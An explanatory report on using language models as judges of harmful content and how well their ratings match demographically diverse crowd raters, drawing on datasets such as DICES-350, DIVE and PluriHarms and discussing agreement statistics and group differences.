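# Language models as judges of harm, compared with diverse crowd raters

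## The question and what a harm judge could be asked to match

To train and test their systems, companies that build chatbots and image generators need to know which prompts, replies and pictures are harmful. For years they paid people to decide, but now they often use a language model. People disagree about harm, partly along lines of age, ethnicity, politics and personal history, so a model's ratings can match the average and still differ from those of most members of a particular group. The question is whether the models reflect the range of views among the people they replace.

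### Harm ratings and who gives them

A harm rating is one rater's answer to a question about one piece of content. Some questions allow only two answers, such as "safe" and "unsafe", and others offer a scale. For *PLURIHARMS*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) paid 100 people to score 150 chatbot prompts from 0 to 100. They gave an example for each end of the scale, a question about the weather in Seattle at 0 and a request for help with child trafficking at 100, and told people to place everything else by their own values. A two-answer question doesn't record whether content is mildly worrying or appalling, but it stays common partly because a filter can only let content through or block it.

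The people in that study were crowd raters, paid workers who signed up through an online platform and needed no specialist training. A policy rater is trained to label content against a written safety policy. A model judge is a language model that does either job. It receives the content, the instructions and the permitted answers, and returns a label or a number.

The most obvious reason to replace crowd raters with language models is cost. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026) reports the cost of both for labelling German TikTok comments that might be hostile to immigrants. Six crowd raters labelled 5,000 comments for $416, about 8 cents a comment. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 labelled 25,974 comments for $28, about a tenth of a cent each.

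Speed matters too, especially when the rules keep changing. OpenAI's *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (2023) describes a process in which policy experts write a rule and label a few examples, and the model then labels the same examples from the rule alone. The experts study where the labels differ, rewrite whatever was unclear in the rule, and repeat the process. OpenAI says this cut the policy revision cycle from months to hours. It also expected the model to label more consistently than human moderators, who interpret the same policy differently and take time to absorb changes.

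Judging harmful material can also distress the people who do it. Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, surveyed 160 professional moderators at one company and found moderate to severe psychological distress in 24.4% of them. Moderators who saw distressing content daily scored about 4.5 points higher on a 40-point distress questionnaire than those who saw it weekly or monthly. Pendse, Gergle and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, report that people who deliberately provoke AI models into harmful output, and then have to document it, describe guilt, nightmares and intrusive thoughts. Crowd raters do somewhat different work, and those in the TikTok study worked a little over four hours each, so the moderators' figures probably overstate the distress a model judge would spare them.

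The judge itself still has to be checked. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure: several people rate each item, the evaluator reduces their ratings to one "gold" label, and the judge passes if it often agrees with those labels. The problems start when the evaluator reduces several people's ratings to one label.

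### Ten raters, four targets

Suppose ten crowd raters read a chatbot's reply and mark it safe (0) or unsafe (1). Three of the four raters over 60 mark it unsafe. The fourth and all six younger raters mark it safe.

A judge could be asked to match any of four targets. The first is the majority label, the answer most raters gave, which here is "safe". The second is a group average, the mean rating among raters who share a characteristic. With safe scored as 0 and unsafe as 1, this is 0.75 for the four older raters and 0 for the six younger ones, while the average over all ten is 0.30. The third is the rating distribution, the share of raters who gave each answer, here 70% safe and 30% unsafe. The fourth is one person's rating, which may differ from the group average. For example, one of the older raters marked the reply safe, although that group averages 0.75.

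Here is how three imaginary judges would do:

| Target | What the raters gave | Judge answers "safe" (0) | Judge answers 0.30 for everybody | Judge answers 0.75 for older raters, 0 for younger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | safe | right | right, if scores below 0.5 count as safe | right, once pooled |
| Pooled average | 0.30 | off by 0.30 | exact | exact, once pooled |
| Older raters' average | 0.75 | off by 0.75 | off by 0.45 | exact |
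| Younger raters' average | 0 | exact | off by 0.30 | exact |
| Rating distribution | 70% safe, 30% unsafe | 100% safe | exact | exact, once pooled |
| Individual ratings | three unsafe, seven safe | 7 of 10 right | 7 of 10 right, after rounding | 9 of 10 right, after rounding |

The judge that answers "safe" matches the majority label but is badly wrong about the older raters. Answering 0.30 matches the pool exactly, but it is wrong for both groups and isn't the view of any individual rater.

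Someone who knew all ten ratings could work out every other row, and someone who knew both group averages and the group sizes could work out the pooled average, but neither works in reverse. When a judge makes errors, its accuracy on one row is a less reliable guide to its accuracy on another, because errors can cancel. Suppose a judge predicts eight of the ten individual ratings correctly, but misses one older rater who said "unsafe" and wrongly predicts that one younger rater said it. Its predictions still average exactly 0.30 overall, but for the older group they average 0.50 instead of 0.75.

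When raters choose between only two answers, the average determines the distribution, but on a longer scale it doesn't. Two prompts can both average 50 out of 100, one because everybody answered 50 and the other because half the raters answered 0 and half answered 100. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports on a contest in predicting disagreement among raters. In one item, which concerns paraphrase rather than harm, four people judged on a scale from −5 to 5 whether two questions about aliens meant the same thing, and they answered −3, −1, 4 and 5. A judge that answered 1.25 would match their average exactly but miss the individual answers by a mean of 3.25 points. The organisers therefore set separate tasks for predicting the distribution and predicting each person's answer, and scored them with different measures. Some entrants predicted the individual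 answers first and combined them into a distribution, which can't be done in reverse because a distribution doesn't show who gave which answer.

### Correlation and inter-rater agreement

Published evaluations seldom show a table like the one above. They usually give a single figure, often the correlation between the judge's scores and the raters' pooled average. Correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the judge's scores rise and fall with that average across items. It doesn't depend on the overall level of the scores, so a judge that scores every reply 0.2 too high can still have a correlation of 1.

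Correlation with the pooled average can also hide one group's disagreement with the judge. If we add three replies to the example, one that every rater marks safe and two that every rater marks unsafe, the pooled averages are 0.30, 0, 1 and 1. A judge that copies the younger raters exactly answers 0, 0, 1 and 1. Its answers have a correlation of 0.97 with the pooled averages and 0.76 with the older raters' averages, and they differ from the older raters' average by 0.75 on the one reply where the groups disagree. Most sets of test items contain many easy cases, which push the correlation up.

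*Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) shows how much a judge's measured agreement depends on whose average the evaluator uses, though it again deals with text quality and not with harm. Three experts and five crowd raters had scored the same 1,600 news summaries. Narayanan had one model score them too and found an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts and 0.04 with the crowd. Carelessness among the crowd raters doesn't readily explain the gap, because each one's scores correlated at about 0.62 with the average of the other four, so they were evidently responding to something in common. Across six models of increasing size, correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while correlation with the crowd stayed near zero. The two panels had worked under different conditions (the experts saw one another's scores before a second round), and the data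 don't establish which panel was right. They do show that a claim that a judge agrees with humans needs to specify which humans.

Inter-rater agreement, by contrast, compares the raters with each other. The simplest measure is the share of pairs who gave the same answer, but it is inflated when one answer dominates. If two people each mark a random 95% of replies safe without reading them, they will agree about 90% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this by dividing the raters' actual disagreement by the disagreement expected if all their answers were shuffled at random, then subtracting the result from 1. Perfect agreement therefore gives 1, and chance-level agreement gives 0. If raters of the same reply differ in 20% of pairs, and shuffled answers would differ in 50%, alpha is 1 − 0.2/0.5 = 0.6.

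Correcting for chance can sharply lower measured agreement. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) asked 20 people whether they personally found each of 200 Twitter posts hateful. Pairs of raters gave the same answer 74% of the time, but Fleiss' kappa, which is closely related to alpha, was only 0.20.

That figure is low, but raters at that level still agree to some extent. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, treat 0.2 as roughly the point above which a set of ratings holds a common signal worth preserving. They also point out that individual people disagree with the majority label, so human raters wouldn't score 100% against it either. On the chatbot reply, three of the ten raters disagree with the majority and so score zero. A judge's 80% agreement with the majority might therefore be poor or excellent,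 depending on how often a typical person agrees with it on the same items.

Alpha is also limited, because it doesn't reflect who disagrees with whom. Ten raters make 45 pairs, and 21 of those pairs disagree on the chatbot reply. In 18 of the 21, one rater is older and the other is younger. If the three "unsafe" marks had come from raters spread across both age groups, 21 pairs would still disagree and alpha would be the same.

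### Which disagreements carry information

None of this would matter much if the three "unsafe" marks were mistakes. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups the sources of disagreement into three kinds: bad task design or careless raters, ambiguous text, and real differences of perspective. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) separates noise, which better instructions or error-checking can remove, from signal, which comes from raters' own beliefs and experience. Guerdan and colleagues add that raters have to pick one answer even when they think "toxic" and "not toxic" are both reasonable. Ten people with the same mixed feelings can then split five to five and appear to hold opposing views.

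Their experiment suggests that this matters in practice. They compared five commercial models as judges of toxicity in online comments. The judge that scored best on the usual agreement measures performed 34% worse than the one they picked after allowing for raters who found both answers reasonable.

An evaluator can't tell from a single item whether a rater's disagreement is a mistake or a considered view. If three of ten raters were picked at random to mark a reply "unsafe", all three would be among the four older raters one time in 30. Across a thousand such replies, an evaluator would see this pattern about 33 times even if the groups did not differ. The evaluator therefore needs to check whether the same people, or the same kind of people, keep disagreeing in the same direction over many items.

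Improving the task can also show how much disagreement comes from its wording. When Hakimi and colleagues first asked raters a single broad question about hostility to immigrants, agreement was very low, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.175. They then split it into two questions, asking whether the comment refers to immigrants or immigration policy and whether it portrays these groups negatively. Alpha for the combined label was 0.49 in a pilot and 0.43 in the main round. The measures differ slightly, so the comparison is rough, but a fair part of the early disagreement seems to have come from the wording. Raters still disagreed more on the second question than on the first, as one would expect if opinion affects their answers, though irony and unclear wording affect them too.

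The team also had an expert relabel 120 of the comments without seeing the crowd's answers. The expert agreed with the crowd majority on 88% of them, and on 96% of those where the crowd was unanimous. This is decent evidence that the majority was not careless, but weaker evidence that the minority was careless, because the expert's labels also reflect one person's point of view.

### One label or many views

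Some uses of harm ratings need a single answer even when raters disagree. A platform that removes posts under a written policy should treat its users the same whichever moderator or model reviews their posts. Röttger and colleagues call this kind of labelling prescriptive, meaning that the guidelines set one standard and raters apply it whether or not they agree with it. If raters then disagree about a label, either someone misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines need work. Outsiders can also read and dispute a written standard.

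Detailed guidelines produce agreement. When a second group of 20 people labelled the same 200 Twitter posts under full written guidance, kappa was 0.78, compared with 0.20 for the first group, who relied on their own feelings. A third group, given only a short definition of hate speech, reached 0.15, no better than the first. So telling a judge or a rater to "label hate speech" does not set a standard. Writing one means choosing whose view of harm to include, and even long guidelines leave gaps that raters fill with their own judgement.

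The first argument for keeping the disagreement is that a majority vote can override the people a statement targets. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) notes that members of the group targeted by a possibly offensive statement often differ from the majority of raters. They are also usually few, and recruitment makes this worse. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) gives the example of older adults, whose views on ageing can differ from those of the mostly young crowd workforce that outvotes them. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on data labelling, goes further and holds that majority voting typically establishes a Western, white and male perspective as the truth. Whether that happens in a particular dataset depends on who its raters were, but a minority can be outvoted in any group of raters.

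Röttger and colleagues call labelling that invites raters' personal views "descriptive". They acknowledge that capturing the spread of opinion on each item takes dozens of raters, perhaps hundreds, from a deliberately chosen population. Most datasets have far fewer. They don't rank descriptive labelling above or below labelling to a single standard, but they criticise datasets whose makers never chose between the two, because these datasets neither apply one standard consistently nor record an interpretable range of beliefs.

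A company that keeps every rating still has to block the reply or let it through. Guerdan and colleagues treat this as a cut-off on the share of raters who call an item harmful, and they regard its level as a policy decision. With a cut-off of one half, the company would let the chatbot's reply through if it counted all ten raters, but block it if it counted only the older four. The company can revisit that choice later if it has kept the individual ratings and knows who gave them. If it stored only the majority label, "safe", it would have to pay for the ratings again.

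## Crowd-rating datasets: how people disagree about harm

Three public datasets on harm from AI systems include every rater's answers, age, gender and ethnicity. Researchers can use them to measure how much people disagree about harm and how much of that disagreement is between demographic groups.

### What the raters saw

DICES-350 (Diversity in Conversational AI Evaluation for Safety) is the oldest of the three. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, took 350 conversations from a larger collection in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. They had 123 people in the United States rate all 350, then excluded 19 of the raters for poor work, such as rushing or giving every conversation the same label. Each rater answered 16 questions about the chatbot's last reply, covering harmful content, bias, misinformation, politics and company policy. If a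 rater answered "yes" to any question, their overall verdict counted as unsafe. By this rule, about 60% of the verdicts were safe, 33% unsafe and 6% unsure.

A trust and safety expert labelled the same conversations, and a pool of five experts checked each label. The expert label differed from the crowd's majority on 34% of the conversations, so a model judge that matched the expert labels perfectly would disagree with the crowd majority just as often. On 30% the expert said unsafe and the crowd said safe, and on 4% it was the other way round. The one-"yes" rule can't explain the experts' greater strictness, since it makes the crowd look stricter. The experts also write the company's rating guidelines, so they were probably applying a policy, while the crowd gave more of its own view.

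DIVE (Diverse Intersectional Visual Evaluation), described in *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025), contains ratings of 1,000 pairs, each a prompt and the picture an image generator made from it. The 637 raters fall into 30 groups of similar size, one for every combination of two genders, three age bands and five ethnicities. Each person rated about 50 pairs, saying how harmful they found the image themselves and how harmful other people would find it.

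PluriHarms is a collection of 150 chatbot prompts that raters scored from 0 to 100. Besides demographics, Li and colleagues asked the raters about their politics, religion, education, experience of online abuse, moral values, empathy and familiarity with AI.

| | DICES-350 | DIVE | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | chatbot conversations of up to five turns | prompts with AI-generated images | prompts to a chatbot |
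| Items | 350 | 1,000 | 150 |
| Raters kept | 104 | 637 | 100 |
| Ratings per item | 104 | about 32 | 100 |
| Possible answers | safe, unsafe, unsure | five points, from 0 to 4 | 0 to 100 |
| Raters' country | US | US and UK | US |

Raters in DIVE agreed only weakly, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.24, but Rastogi and colleagues had sought out images that divide people. The prompt-image pairs came from Adversarial Nibbler, a public contest to find innocent-looking prompts that lead image generators to produce unsafe pictures. Five policy raters had already checked each entry, and the team gave priority to entries on which those five and the submitter did not all agree. All six had called 44% of the pairs in the whole contest unsafe, compared with under 6% of the pairs in DIVE.

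Li and colleagues also favored prompts in the middle of the harm range. They had a language model write 11 versions of each of 5,692 prompts, at levels running from harmless to plainly harmful. They then picked 150 of these versions, with a target of 64% from the three middle levels and only 2% from the two ends. Raters' scores rose with the intended level of harm (a correlation of 0.59), and raters disagreed most about prompts at middle to fairly high levels.

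The disagreement rates in DIVE and PluriHarms don't describe ordinary traffic. Most of what people type into a chatbot is mundane, and raters would presumably agree about nearly all of it. DICES-350 is less extreme, but its conversations still come from people who were trying to cause trouble. All three datasets cover hard cases, where it matters most whose view a judge follows.

### How large the group differences are

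In DIVE, Black raters gave higher harm scores than White raters, and women gave higher scores than men. Rastogi and colleagues express each gap as the probability that a score from one group is higher than a score from the other. This probability was 0.57 for Black raters compared with White raters and 0.55 for women compared with men. Comparisons of this kind conventionally count a tie as half a win for each side, so 0.5 means no difference. In 100 such comparisons, the Black rater would give the higher score 14 more times than the White rater, and the woman 10 more times than the man. These figures account for the raters' other characteristics and the topic of the image. For the youngest and oldest age bands, the probability was 0.503, a difference that is statistically significant in a dataset this big but hardly matters in practice.

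Those numbers come from the question about personal harm. When raters estimated how harmful other people would find the same images, the probabilities fell to 0.53 and 0.52. The gap between Black and White raters' average scores also narrowed, from 0.43 to 0.20 on the scale from 0 to 4. Black raters averaged 1.20 and White raters 0.77 for harm to themselves, compared with 1.35 and 1.15 for harm to others. People seem to differ more in their own reactions than in their guesses about everyone else's. An evaluator who asks raters whether other people would find an image harmful will therefore record less group disagreement than one who asks the same raters whether they find it harmful themselves.

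Li and colleagues measured group effects in PluriHarms differently, by calculating how much of the variance in scores (a measure of their spread) rater traits and prompt features could explain. Rater traits, taken one by one, explained about 2%. Adding combinations of traits, such as education together with a caring and open-minded outlook, raised this to about 7%. Prompt features, such as whether the prompt involved harm to children, self-harm or crime, explained about 27%. If the scores had a standard deviation of 30 points, predictions from single traits would have a standard deviation of about 4.6 points, and predictions from prompt features would have a standard deviation of about 16.

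Gender also predicted harm scores in PluriHarms, as did several traits that DIVE wasn't designed around. Raters who had encountered more toxicity online or used social media more gave higher harm scores, while men, liberals and more educated raters gave lower ones. Race and ethnicity didn't predict scores on their own, but they slightly changed how much weight raters gave to harm to children. With only 100 raters, PluriHarms could easily miss an ethnic gap that shows up among DIVE's 637.

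The percentages also depend on which prompts were in the test. Li and colleagues mostly used prompts from the middle of the harm range, which shrinks the differences between prompts. If they had added a few hundred clearly harmless or clearly harmful prompts, such as weather questions and trafficking requests, the prompts would have explained far more of the variance and the raters' traits far less, even though the raters' opinions were the same.

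*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023), the largest analysis, pools DICES-350 with its sister dataset of 990 conversations, which had raters in both India and the US. It covers 101,286 verdicts by 252 raters. Its multilevel model, a form of regression, gives every rater and every conversation its own baseline before estimating the effects of ethnicity, gender, age and education. Without those baselines, the verdicts of one strict person who rated hundreds of conversations could be mistaken for a group difference.

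Ethnicity alone made no clear difference to the verdicts, and the evidence for an effect of gender alone was weak, but some combinations of the two showed differences. East Asian women were roughly half as likely as White men to call a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were less likely than White raters of either gender to call one safe. Indigenous raters' verdicts varied most with severity. Their estimated chance of saying "unsafe" rose from 20% for conversations that experts considered benign to 53% for extreme ones, compared with a rise of 11 points for White raters. But only ten raters identified as Indigenous, so two or three unusual people could account for much of this difference.

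Two other results from the analysis are hard to use. Homan and colleagues report a strong effect of age, but they say in one place that older people gave fewer "safe" ratings and in another that they gave fewer "unsafe" ones. They also attribute 28% to 30% of the variance to their general factors, compared with the 2% in PluriHarms. Those factors include the round of data collection, and one round deliberately had a higher share of unsafe conversations, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of demographics.

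Groups of raters that differ little on average can still differ a lot on particular content. In one DICES-350 conversation, the user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully promises to be there when the user gets back. Of the 23 Black raters, 70% called this unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters. Homan and colleagues picked the conversation as an illustration, so it isn't typical. The 34-point gap is also imprecise, even with over 100 raters in total, with a standard 95% confidence interval of about 7 to 61 points.

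### Why a small effect can change a verdict

Even a figure of 2% can matter to an evaluator, because a filter must either block or allow, and that decision depends on which side of the cut-off the average rating falls.

Suppose two equally large groups have average ratings 0.3 apart, and ratings within each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Group membership then explains about 2% of the variance, much like the single traits in PluriHarms. If the cut-off for an item lies exactly between the two averages, a panel of five people from the stricter group will flag it 63% of the time, and a panel of five from the other group 37% of the time. With panels of 100, the gap widens to 93% and 7%, because a larger panel cancels out personal differences but not a difference that the whole group shares. The choice of group would hardly matter for an item a full standard deviation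 above the cut-off, since both panels of five would flag it at least 97% of the time.

Rastogi and colleagues ran a version of this test on the real ratings in DIVE. For each image, they drew five ratings from one group and five from everyone else, averaged each set, and checked whether one average would lead to flagging the image and the other to passing it. They repeated the draw 100 times and counted only the images on which the two sets split in the same direction in at least half the draws.

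The "bias" category has 450 pairs and covers hateful and stereotyped images. Black, Latinx and South Asian raters each flagged 24 to 28 of these pairs (5% or 6%) that the other raters passed, and White raters passed 17 that the rest flagged. In each of the three categories (bias, sexually explicit and violent), women flagged 9 to 14 images that men passed, and they also flagged most of what men flagged. Age made little difference except on bias, where the youngest raters flagged more.

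Requiring a split in half the repeats rules out chance differences between panels drawn from the same large pool. If each panel has a probability p of flagging an image, the first will flag it and the second pass it with probability p(1 − p), which is never more than a quarter. But DIVE has only about six ratings of each image from each ethnic group, so a hundred draws of five keep reusing the same few people. If those six happened to be strict, the split would appear in every repeat. Some of the 24 to 28 images would probably drop off the list with fresh raters. The result for gender is more secure, because it rests on about 16 ratings per image from each gender.

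### Agreement inside and outside a group

A group can also stand out by agreeing with itself. Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, proposed a measure of this called the group association index:

index = agreement among members of the group ÷ agreement between members and outsiders

Prabhakaran and colleagues measured agreement among members of a group with Krippendorff's alpha, and agreement with outsiders with a similar measure that pairs each member with a non-member. An index of 1 means that members agree with one another no more than with outsiders. To check whether a value could be due to chance, they shuffled the raters' demographic details many times and counted how often the random groups scored as far from the norm.

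White men had the highest index in DICES-350. They agreed with each other at 0.218 and with everyone else at 0.173, a ratio of 1.26. Much of their agreement came from a shared preference for "safe", which they chose nearly three times as often as "unsafe". Asian women had the lowest index, 0.54, because they agreed with other raters at 0.134 but with each other at only 0.073. Grouping raters by age or gender alone produced no significant index, and among the ethnic groups only Latine raters had one, at 1.14. However, the dataset included only nine White men and nine Asian women, and only the White men's index remained significant after a correction for the number of groups tested.

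When a group's index is low, its average rating may not represent its members well. If Asian women in DICES-350 disagree with each other more than with other people, their average describes few of them, and a judge that matched that average would not have captured a shared view. The index also does not measure whether a group leans towards rating content harmful or harmless, since a group that finds everything harmful and one that finds everything harmless can both have a high value.

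In DIVE, young Black raters were the most cohesive. The index was 1.38 for Black members of Generation Z (aged 18 to 27) and 1.29 for Black millennials, but 1.12 for Black raters as a whole. It was 1.02 for White men, who had ranked first in DICES-350. Here too, cohesion is relative to the full pool, and even the most cohesive group disagreed a great deal. Agreement was 0.33 among the Generation Z Black raters, compared with 0.24 for the full pool.

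Prabhakaran and colleagues found yet another pattern when 4,309 people in 21 countries rated how offensive social media posts are. Most world regions had an index significantly above 1, including 1.36 for sub-Saharan Africa and 1.31 for North America, and age also mattered. *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups*, an earlier report on the image ratings that became DIVE, likewise concludes that group differences over images differ from those known for text. The studies also differ in their raters, countries and questions, so they can't show that the type of content is the cause. But they give an evaluator reason to doubt that a judge that tracks group views on one kind of content will also track them on another.

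### Whether a 3 means the same from everyone

Comparing average scores assumes that people use the scale in the same way. Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, tested this assumption on DIVE. They first classified images as safe or unsafe, using either the policy raters' labels or the ratings of the rest of the crowd. Then, for each group and each score from 0 to 4, they calculated the share of images with that score that were classified as unsafe.

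If a group gives higher scores to worse content, the share of images that policy raters call unsafe should rise with each score. If policy raters called 10% of a group's 1s unsafe, 30% of its 2s, 30% of its 3s and 60% of its 4s, the group would be telling mild images from severe ones, but its 3s would not indicate worse content than its 2s. Mishra and colleagues therefore measured separately whether each higher score marks worse content and whether unsafe images get higher scores than safe ones overall.

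Latinx and East Asian groups ordered the images least well when judged against the policy raters, although they separated unsafe from safe images about as well as other groups did. Black groups came last on both measures when judged against the rest of the crowd. So Black raters disagreed most with other raters, yet their ratings matched the written policy reasonably well. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the policy may cover harms to historically marginalised groups better than the crowd's collective judgement does. They didn't test that explanation, but the result is a good reason not to assume that raters who disagree with the crowd are careless.

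A repeat of the analysis used a dataset of 107,620 online comments that people had rated for toxicity. LGBTQ raters and raters for whom religion was important matched the rest of the crowd's ordering of the comments less closely. Raters aged 18 to 24 matched it best.

Differences in how groups use the rating scale make it harder to compare a model judge with group averages. Part of the 0.43-point gap between Black and White raters in DIVE could come from these differences rather than from how harmful each group finds the images. A judge that reproduced the gap exactly would have learned some mixture of the two.

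### How good a yardstick the crowd is

Most projects can't afford panels like these. Aroyo and colleagues put the usual number at three to five raters per conversation, so the labels depend partly on who happens to be chosen. If 40% of a population would call a reply unsafe, a majority of five randomly chosen members will call it unsafe about 32% of the time. A majority of 104 will do so between 1% and 2% of the time. If an evaluator used panels of five, a judge that correctly predicted the population's majority would be marked wrong on nearly a third of such replies. Group averages are even less reliable, because a panel of five may include only one member of a given group, or none.

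The raters also come from a small part of the world. DICES-350 and PluriHarms used only raters in the US, while DIVE used raters in the US and UK and required fluent English. The 21-country dataset is much broader, but it concerns offensive posts rather than the behaviour of AI systems.

The demographic labels also don't always describe groups that share much. To fill its 30 groups, the DIVE team counted Middle Eastern raters as East Asian and Southeast Asian raters as South Asian, and it recruited only men and women. In the analysis by Homan and colleagues, East Asian and South Asian women leaned in opposite directions, so a single "Asian" category, such as the one in DICES-350, could average out their differences from other raters.

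People who sign up to rate harmful content may differ from people who don't. For DIVE, Rastogi and colleagues recruited only people who had agreed in advance to see harmful content, which presumably left out many of those whom such images upset most. They also required at least a technical or community college education. In PluriHarms, more educated raters gave lower harm scores. If the same holds for images, DIVE slightly understates how harmful the public would find its images. PluriHarms recruited raters first come, first served from 202 people who had passed a short reading test.

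Quality checks can bias a dataset by making raters seem to agree more than they did. Homan and colleagues treated disagreeing with others "at an anomalously high rate" as one warning sign of an unreliable rater, and Rastogi and colleagues flagged anyone who chose "not harmful" more than 35 times. Both teams reviewed the flagged raters by hand before excluding any, which helps, but a sincere person with unusual views is more likely to face that review than a careless one whose answers match the majority's. Rastogi and colleagues left the excluded raters in the public dataset, so other researchers can check how much the exclusions matter.

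A newer worry is that some crowd raters ask a language model for the answers. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) reports results from the same five-minute survey on two recruitment platforms, with the same entry requirements. Its checks flagged 8% of 50 people on Prolific for using a language model, and 83.7% of 49 on Amazon Mechanical Turk. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk group also had closely related internet addresses, a possible sign of coordination.

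DIVE and PluriHarms both recruited through Prolific, so the lower figure is the relevant one for them. It amounts to four people, and the true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 19%. The survey also didn't involve rating harm, and people have less reason to use a model when picking a number on a scale than when writing an answer. But when a rater does use one, the evaluator records the model's opinion under that person's age and ethnicity. That would make the groups look more alike, and model judges look closer to people, than they are.

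## Comparing an uninstructed model judge with the crowd and its groups

The simplest way to use a model judge is to give it the content and the question without telling it whose view to take. Its answers will still be closer to some people's than to others', and researchers can measure these differences with a dataset that records who gave each rating. Movva, Koh and Pierson (2024) made this comparison for chatbot safety in *Annotation alignment*, using the conversations and raters of DICES-350. The models they tested are now old, but later studies have had the same statistical problems.

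### GPT-4 against 112 raters

Movva and colleagues asked five models to score each of the 350 conversations from 1 (completely safe) to 5 (definitely unsafe). They correlated the scores with the pooled average, the share of raters who had called the reply unsafe. They kept 112 raters, dropping 11 who had disagreed with the majority more than 80% of the time, and counted "unsure" as safe. GPT-4 had the highest correlation, provided it wrote a one-sentence analysis before giving its score. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B came close, at 0.60, and the other three models had correlations between 0.45 and 0.57.

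| Source of the ratings | Correlation with the pooled average |
|---|---|
| The median rater, answering safe or unsafe | 0.51 |
| GPT-4, reduced to safe or unsafe | 0.59 |
| GPT-4, on the scale from 1 to 5 | 0.61 |
| The average of three random raters | 0.72 |
| A random half of the raters, compared with the other half | 0.95 |

The fair comparison with a single rater is GPT-4's correlation of 0.59 against the median rater's 0.51, because the raters had no five-point scale to use. If a company wants to know how the whole pool would rank these conversations, and can get only one opinion on each, GPT-4's opinion is a better guide than a typical rater's, though about a fifth of the raters did better than GPT-4. The comparison doesn't show that GPT-4 is a better judge of harm than the median rater, since a person with a sincere but unusual view also gets a low correlation.

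Most projects use more than one rater, and the average of three reached 0.72 because their personal quirks partly cancel. The standard Spearman–Brown formula for averaging raters gives about 0.64 for two, so one GPT-4 verdict is worth roughly one and a half raters by that measure. Asking GPT-4 three times would not bring the same gain as asking three people, because a model mostly repeats its own errors. When Movva and colleagues ran their models twice on conversations from the sister dataset, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.94 or higher.

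The figure of 0.95 shows that the pooled average is stable. Another 56 people recruited in the same way would rank the conversations almost identically, so noise in the human ratings can't explain why GPT-4 falls short. But two random halves contain roughly the same mix of people, so their averages would agree even if the groups within them did not.

### Where GPT-4 and the crowd parted

GPT-4 and the majority of raters gave opposite verdicts on 48 of the 350 conversations, or 14%. The company's expert labels differed from the majority on 34%.

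In 27 of the 48 conversations, the raters judged the chatbot's replies unsafe and GPT-4 rated them safe, and 17 of those involved medical, legal, financial or personal advice. In one of these, a user admitted to cheating on their wife and asked what to do, and the chatbot recommended open and honest communication. About 77% of the raters called this unsafe, while GPT-4 gave it the safest possible score. GPT-4 was stricter in the other 21. In 15 of them, the chatbot had either produced a stereotype, often a flattering one, or responded blandly to a hateful remark. When a user declared white people the best race in every way, the chatbot replied that this was a bold statement. Only 35% of raters objected, but GPT-4 scored the reply 3, which counted as unsafe.

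The two kinds of disagreement nearly cancel out. A company that replaced this crowd with GPT-4 would get only six fewer unsafe verdicts in total, but it would let through more advice and block more lukewarm replies to racism. Neither the overall rate of unsafe verdicts nor the correlation would show these changes.

These disagreements may not come from different values. GPT-4's prompt defined unsafe replies as harmful, biased, misinformed, political or polarising, and didn't mention advice. The raters' full guidelines are not public and may have included an instruction about advice that GPT-4 wasn't given. If so, a better prompt might remove much of the disagreement.

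### Why the test for group differences found nothing

Movva and colleagues also correlated GPT-4's scores with the average ratings of ten groups, one for each combination of five ethnicities and two genders. These correlations can't be compared directly, because a small group's average is noisier than a large one's, which lowers its correlation with any judge. So the team shuffled the raters' demographic details 5,000 times, as Prabhakaran and colleagues had done. Every real group's correlation fell within the range that held 99% of the correlations from the shuffled data.

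That range was wide, though, running from 0.44 to 0.64 for Latinx women. If chance variation follows a bell curve, the test would detect a real shortfall of 0.05 for that group only about one time in ten. The shortfall would have to be about 0.13 for the test to detect it four times in five. The range is wide because the groups are small. With 112 raters in ten groups, a typical group has 11 members, and one or two unusual raters can shift its average. Adding conversations would help less than adding raters, because the same few people would be rating them.

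An analysis can easily miss this limit if it treats every rating as independent evidence. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) used the DICES-350 ratings to simulate two judges. One was a perfect stand-in for the crowd, and the other was the same except that 30% of its answers were changed at random. They then looked for the best way to allocate 1,000 ratings to tell the two apart. On two measures of error, the best design used 40 raters per conversation when they drew raters afresh for each conversation, as if nobody had rated more than one, and 100 when they kept each person's ratings together. An earlier simulation, *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), found that telling two models apart by average error required at least 25 raters per item, even with 1,000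 items. Both studies compare judges rather than groups of raters, but a comparison of groups has to rely on far fewer people.

Given the null result, GPT-4 may be equally close to every group, or noticeably further from some by an amount the test couldn't detect. Even equal correlations wouldn't make it neutral, because correlation doesn't measure the overall level of the scores, and GPT-4 plainly had leanings on advice and stereotypes. When Omar and colleagues applied a different test to newer models on the same data, three of the four that passed with the pooled raters failed with the Latinx raters.

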